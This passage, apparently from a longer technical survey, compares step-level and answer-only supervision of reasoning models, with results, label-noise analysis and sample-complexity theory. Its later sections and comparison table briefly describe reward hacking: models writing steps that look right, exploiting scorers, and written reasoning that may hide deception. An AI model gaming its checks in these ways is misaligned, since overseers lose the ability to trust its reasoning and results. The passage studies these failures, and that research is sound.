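Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers trained a reward model based on GPT-4 on these labels and used it to choose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

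The step-trained model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths. It chose the right answer to 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the answer-trained model did worse than the majority vote.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. The answer-trained model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random. For the step-trained model, the researchers picked solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, since these contain a mistake that the current reward model failed to detect. They estimate that selecting solutions this way makes each label as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

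They therefore ran a smaller experiment, training several reward models on the same solutions and varying only the labels. To save money, they used the large step-trained model to supply the labels instead of people. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large model's labels on whole solutions came second, and labels from checking only the final answer came last.

The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label shows the harm done by counting a solution as correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. The remaining gap shows the value of knowing where the first mistake is, although a small model that learns from a large model's judgement of each step also gets much more information than one that learns from a single judgement of the whole solution.

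The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Lightman and colleagues tested how well a reward model chooses among solutions, and did not use it to train the model that wrote them. When Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test, step labels lowered the share of wrong answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%, but their problems were much easier and they used a small fraction of the labels that Lightman and colleagues did.

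### Labels from sampled continuations

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements, so many now let a model continue a solution several times from each step and see how often it reaches the known answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn K continuations into a label:

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

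hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Hard and soft labels can both pass a wrong step or fail a correct one, as can the science labels in *Sci-PRM*. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 20% of its continuations, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, so the step's hard label is "correct" 83% of the time. The soft label averages 0.2, but eight samples are too few to distinguish that from the 0.3 average of a correct step in a hard problem.

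Xie and colleagues found that hard labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models did not produce better labels. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% agreement, while two specialised maths models with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66% and 67%. Labels from a model that is good at correcting itself miss more mistakes.

To remedy this, they use a language model to check each successful continuation and discount it if it succeeded by undoing the step in question. Then, during training, they replace any label that differs greatly from the reward model's own score with that score. The table shows how well the resulting reward models tell sound steps from flawed ones, and how often they choose a right answer from eight solutions.

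| Method of choosing | Judging steps (F1) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one solution only | – | 72.7% |
| Most common of eight answers | – | 75.8% |
| Reward model, hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| – without self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| – and with labels revised in training | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on 12 times as many examples | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| Perfect choice | – | 81.8% |

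The reward model trained on uncorrected labels chose worse answers than the language model gave in a single attempt. Cleaning the labels fixed that, but even the best reward model beat a majority vote by only 0.3 points. Eight solutions may be too few to show a reward model's value, since the advantage over voting grew with the number of solutions in Lightman and colleagues' experiment. Still, a large improvement in judging steps produced a much smaller improvement in choosing answers.

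### When step rewards didn't help

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure. Each problem in one of its two datasets gives the price of a restaurant dish and a list of price comparisons, such as "6 roast beef sandwiches cost 198 dollars more than 5 ice cream sundaes". The model has to work out another dish's price in 5 to 14 steps. In half the problems, one necessary comparison is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown".

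None of the step rewards the researchers tried helped any of their three models on either dataset, even though the task seems ideal for step rewards because every intermediate price has a known value. They tried matching the model's stated prices against the true ones, having a language model judge the steps, and scoring steps by the model's uncertainty. Changing how they divided the text into steps or how they combined the step rewards with the answer reward did not help either.

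The table shows what happened with other kinds of training on the price problems, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating gold solutions | 53.7 | 17.8 | 66.5 |
| Answer rewards | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Answer rewards, easier problems first | 94.1 | 50.0 | 97.1 |
| Answer rewards, gold solution added | 65.7 | 60.6 | 99.3 |

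With answer rewards alone, all three models learned to write "Unknown" every time. They almost never solved an answerable problem at the start, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

In the last row, the researchers add a gold solution to the model's five attempts. If all five fail with a reward of 0 and the gold solution gets 1, the average reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is 0.37. The gold solution's score relative to the group is then (1 − 1/6) / 0.37 = 2.2 and each failed attempt's is −0.45, so training can push the model towards the gold solution.

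The study is evidence against step rewards but not against step annotations, because the successful method trains the model on complete gold reasoning. However, two of the three models learned the task from answer rewards alone when they started with easier problems, so they had apparently lacked early successes rather than information about steps.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues published no scores for the step-reward runs, so it is unclear whether the models failed to earn the rewards or earned them without learning to solve the problems. The models were also small. The 7-billion-parameter models that benefited from execution-based rewards had first learned from worked explanations. The researchers' other objection to step rewards, that a reward suited to linear equations has to be redesigned for logic, applies more generally.

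### Do step labels reduce the number of examples needed?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, answer-only training needs more examples than step supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This holds even though a final answer seems to carry much less information than a label on every step.

Their setting is a fixed collection of n attempts, each with H steps and a known total reward R. The learner looks for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. It minimises

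Σ (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_H − R)²

over all the attempts, and then treats these estimates as if they were real step labels. When the learner uses them to predict the average reward of a new policy (a way of choosing steps), its error is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of reward functions it considers, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C measures how well the old attempts cover what the new policy does. If solutions become twice as long, keeping the same bound requires eight times as many attempts.

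If different attempts reach the same intermediate position by different routes and continue from it in different ways, errors in r̂ can't cancel in all of them. Overrating one step and underrating the next may still give the right sum for one attempt, but some of the other sums will be wrong, and the error will show up in the fit.

The result depends on three assumptions: the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among those considered, and the old attempts cover the new policy's choices. C is the largest factor by which the new policy makes a given choice in a given position more often than the old attempts did.

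Coverage is the difficulty for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. When a model writes text, its position is the entire text so far, so two solutions never reach the same position once they differ. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten steps in a particular solution, the ratio for that solution is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

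The assumption that rewards add up also matters. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that even when rewards do add up, any algorithm that learns from answer-only labels needs more attempts by a factor of H. If an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, learning may require on the order of 2^H attempts. For example, if a lock has ten switches and one working combination, someone who learns only whether it opened may need about a thousand attempts, while someone who sees which switches are right needs one or two.

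Many maths problems are like the lock because one wrong step usually ruins the answer. But a language model starts out better than random guessing. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 12% of attempts, which gives it successes to learn from. The price problems show what happens when a model lacks those successes.

Answer-only feedback is again often sufficient if the learner can gather new attempts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove this for a broad class of problems in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. But they also construct a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, whereas with step rewards it grows only quadratically.

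*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies learning by imitation rather than from rewards. It compares learning from full worked solutions with learning from only their last token, which is the answer. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on solution length when the learner sees full solutions, but with answers alone it can grow with length at almost any rate, from not at all to proportionally, depending on the kind of process that produces the solutions. The theory assumes that each question has a single correct output.

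How much the steps help depends on what they reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often a wrong rule produces the same steps *and* the same answer as the right one:

information = −log P(same steps and same answer)

The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the information each example gives for ruling out the wrong rule that is hardest to detect. Suppose that rule gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions but writes steps that differ from the correct ones on half of all questions. With answers alone, the information per example is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. With steps, it is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. If the wrong rule's steps differed only when its answer did, the step labels would add no information.

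Step supervision can need fewer examples than answer-only supervision and still cost more. For training a model to verify solutions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) says step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of n / ln n for a solution with n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. But if labelling one step costs as much as labelling one answer, a 20-step solution costs 20 times as much to label, and the whole set costs about three times as much as the answer-only set. The thesis recommends step supervision only if developers can verify that none of the steps is redundant.

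Sampled continuations can be used to estimate a solution's chance of success after each step. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding the *change* in this chance leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of success. A useful step raises this to 80%, a restatement leaves it there, and the final step raises it to 100%. If each step's reward is the chance of success after it, the restatement receives 0.8 even though it didn't improve the chance. If the reward is the change, the three steps receive 0.3, 0 and 0.2.

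All of these theorems define success by the reward or the final answer, so they don't show that a model trained only on answers will reason correctly. Uesato and colleagues found that step supervision and answer-only supervision differed more in the correctness of the reasoning than in the final answers.

### What each kind of check costs and misses

The table compares four ways to supervise steps, using figures from the datasets and experiments above and in earlier sections.

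| | Programs | Supporting facts | Human step ratings | Learned step scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per example | about $2 for a FinQA question, including its facts | about 44 cents for a MuSiQue question, including its sub-questions | about 11 judgements per competition maths solution | about 60 sampled continuations per training solution, then little per score |
| What it checks | the calculation | where the information came from | any step the rater understands | resemblance to steps labelled as good |
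| Other valid solutions | pass if equivalent to the gold program | lose marks if they use other facts | pass if the rater follows them | may score badly if unfamiliar |
| Noise | experts corrected 52% of the gold queries in one SQL sample | people matched both the answer and all the facts for 52% of HotpotQA questions | about 20% of labels dropped in 2022 | continuation labels wrong for 33% to 39% of steps |
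| Tasks | calculations, database queries, code | questions about documents | anything raters can judge | anything with enough labelled examples |
| Ways to game it | print a memorised answer | retrieve or name everything | write steps that look right | find wording that the scorer likes |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because the examples differ in length and difficulty. A gold program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to reuse, whereas a human rating applies only to one solution by one model. Programs and facts are therefore a better choice than human ratings for repeated testing or long training runs, provided the gold annotations are correct.

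### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose a test asks a model to judge steps as right or wrong, and a share e of the gold labels is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, its measured accuracy is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The first term covers correct judgements that meet a correct label. The second covers wrong judgements that happen to meet a wrong label.

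| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 20% wrong | 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 62% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% | 59% |

If 35% of the labels are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of labels derived from sampled continuations, a perfect judge scores 65%. A true difference of ten points between two judges shrinks to a measured difference of three, which would be easy to miss with a small test set. A judge that had learned to reproduce the labels' mistakes would score higher than a perfect one.

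The limit is tighter when a whole solution has to match. If each of ten step labels has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right for only about 60% of problems, and a perfect solver would match the complete annotation only on those.

### One gold path, many valid solutions

A step check can penalise correct reasoning. In the school-water question, a model that calculated each student's weekly use would miss a reward for stating the school's daily use, although both methods give 65,016 litres.

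Hanneke and colleagues raise the same problem for their theory, because a theorem can have several valid proofs and a realistic measure would have to accept them all. There is also evidence from the 2026 training experiment by Huang, Hou and colleagues, in which a reward that required models to find facts in order of dependence did worse on two of three datasets than one that accepted them in any order.

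Defenders of gold programs can reply that a check can accept more than one path. In a 2026 SQL study, Zhu, Choi and colleagues brought a model up to the human level partly by rewarding queries equivalent to the gold query. Liu, Dhole and colleagues group the gold solution with five of the model's own attempts. If two of those attempts reach the right answer by other routes, they get the same positive score as the gold solution, even if they got there by luck.

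Equivalence checks still reject a solution based on different facts, such as the school's water bill, even if that is the better source.

### Tasks without a formal answer

Programs suit questions that have a computable answer. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents can have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on context or much later consequences. Developers can train reward models for such tasks, but the scores only approximate what the developers want, and a model trained on them can learn to exploit them.

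This could support step supervision by people, since the rule of thumb from Uesato and colleagues is to supervise the process when the outcome is hard to measure. But the survey also notes that human evaluation gets more expensive as solutions get longer, and that evaluators may need help from a model when a task approaches expert difficulty.

Supporters of formal checks reply that parts of an open-ended task can still be checked. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker for financial questions that verifies the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each citation while the system works, without gold answers. A similar checker could verify much of a report on whether a school should install water-saving taps, including the price of the taps, the litres saved and the years until they pay for themselves.

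It couldn't determine whether those were the right calculations, or how to weigh the savings against a month of building work. A model rewarded for the checkable parts might also fill its report with sums and neglect the judgement the school needs.

### Better steps or better-looking steps

Any reward for visible steps may teach a model to write steps that the checker scores highly. In a mild example, a model could earn the full bonus from the knowledge-graph rewards of 2026 by naming two of the three concepts on a path, without explaining how they were connected. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps don't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, especially in areas where deception might be advantageous.

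In 2026, Kim and colleagues trained a search model on step scores. It had fewer flawed steps behind its right answers, but the same language model labelled the training steps and judged the final ones, so some of that improvement may come from matching a style that the language model rates highly. The search model also gave slightly more right answers, which style can't explain.

This objection applies less to checks by execution, because confident wording doesn't affect an interpreter. But the interpreter doesn't check the prose around the values.

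Answer-only training can also produce reasoning that the answers hardly depend on, as happened on some tasks with a model that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained this way in 2026. Developers can add a reward for that dependence, but they then need to confirm the result with a test that the training never rewarded, such as changing a number in the input.
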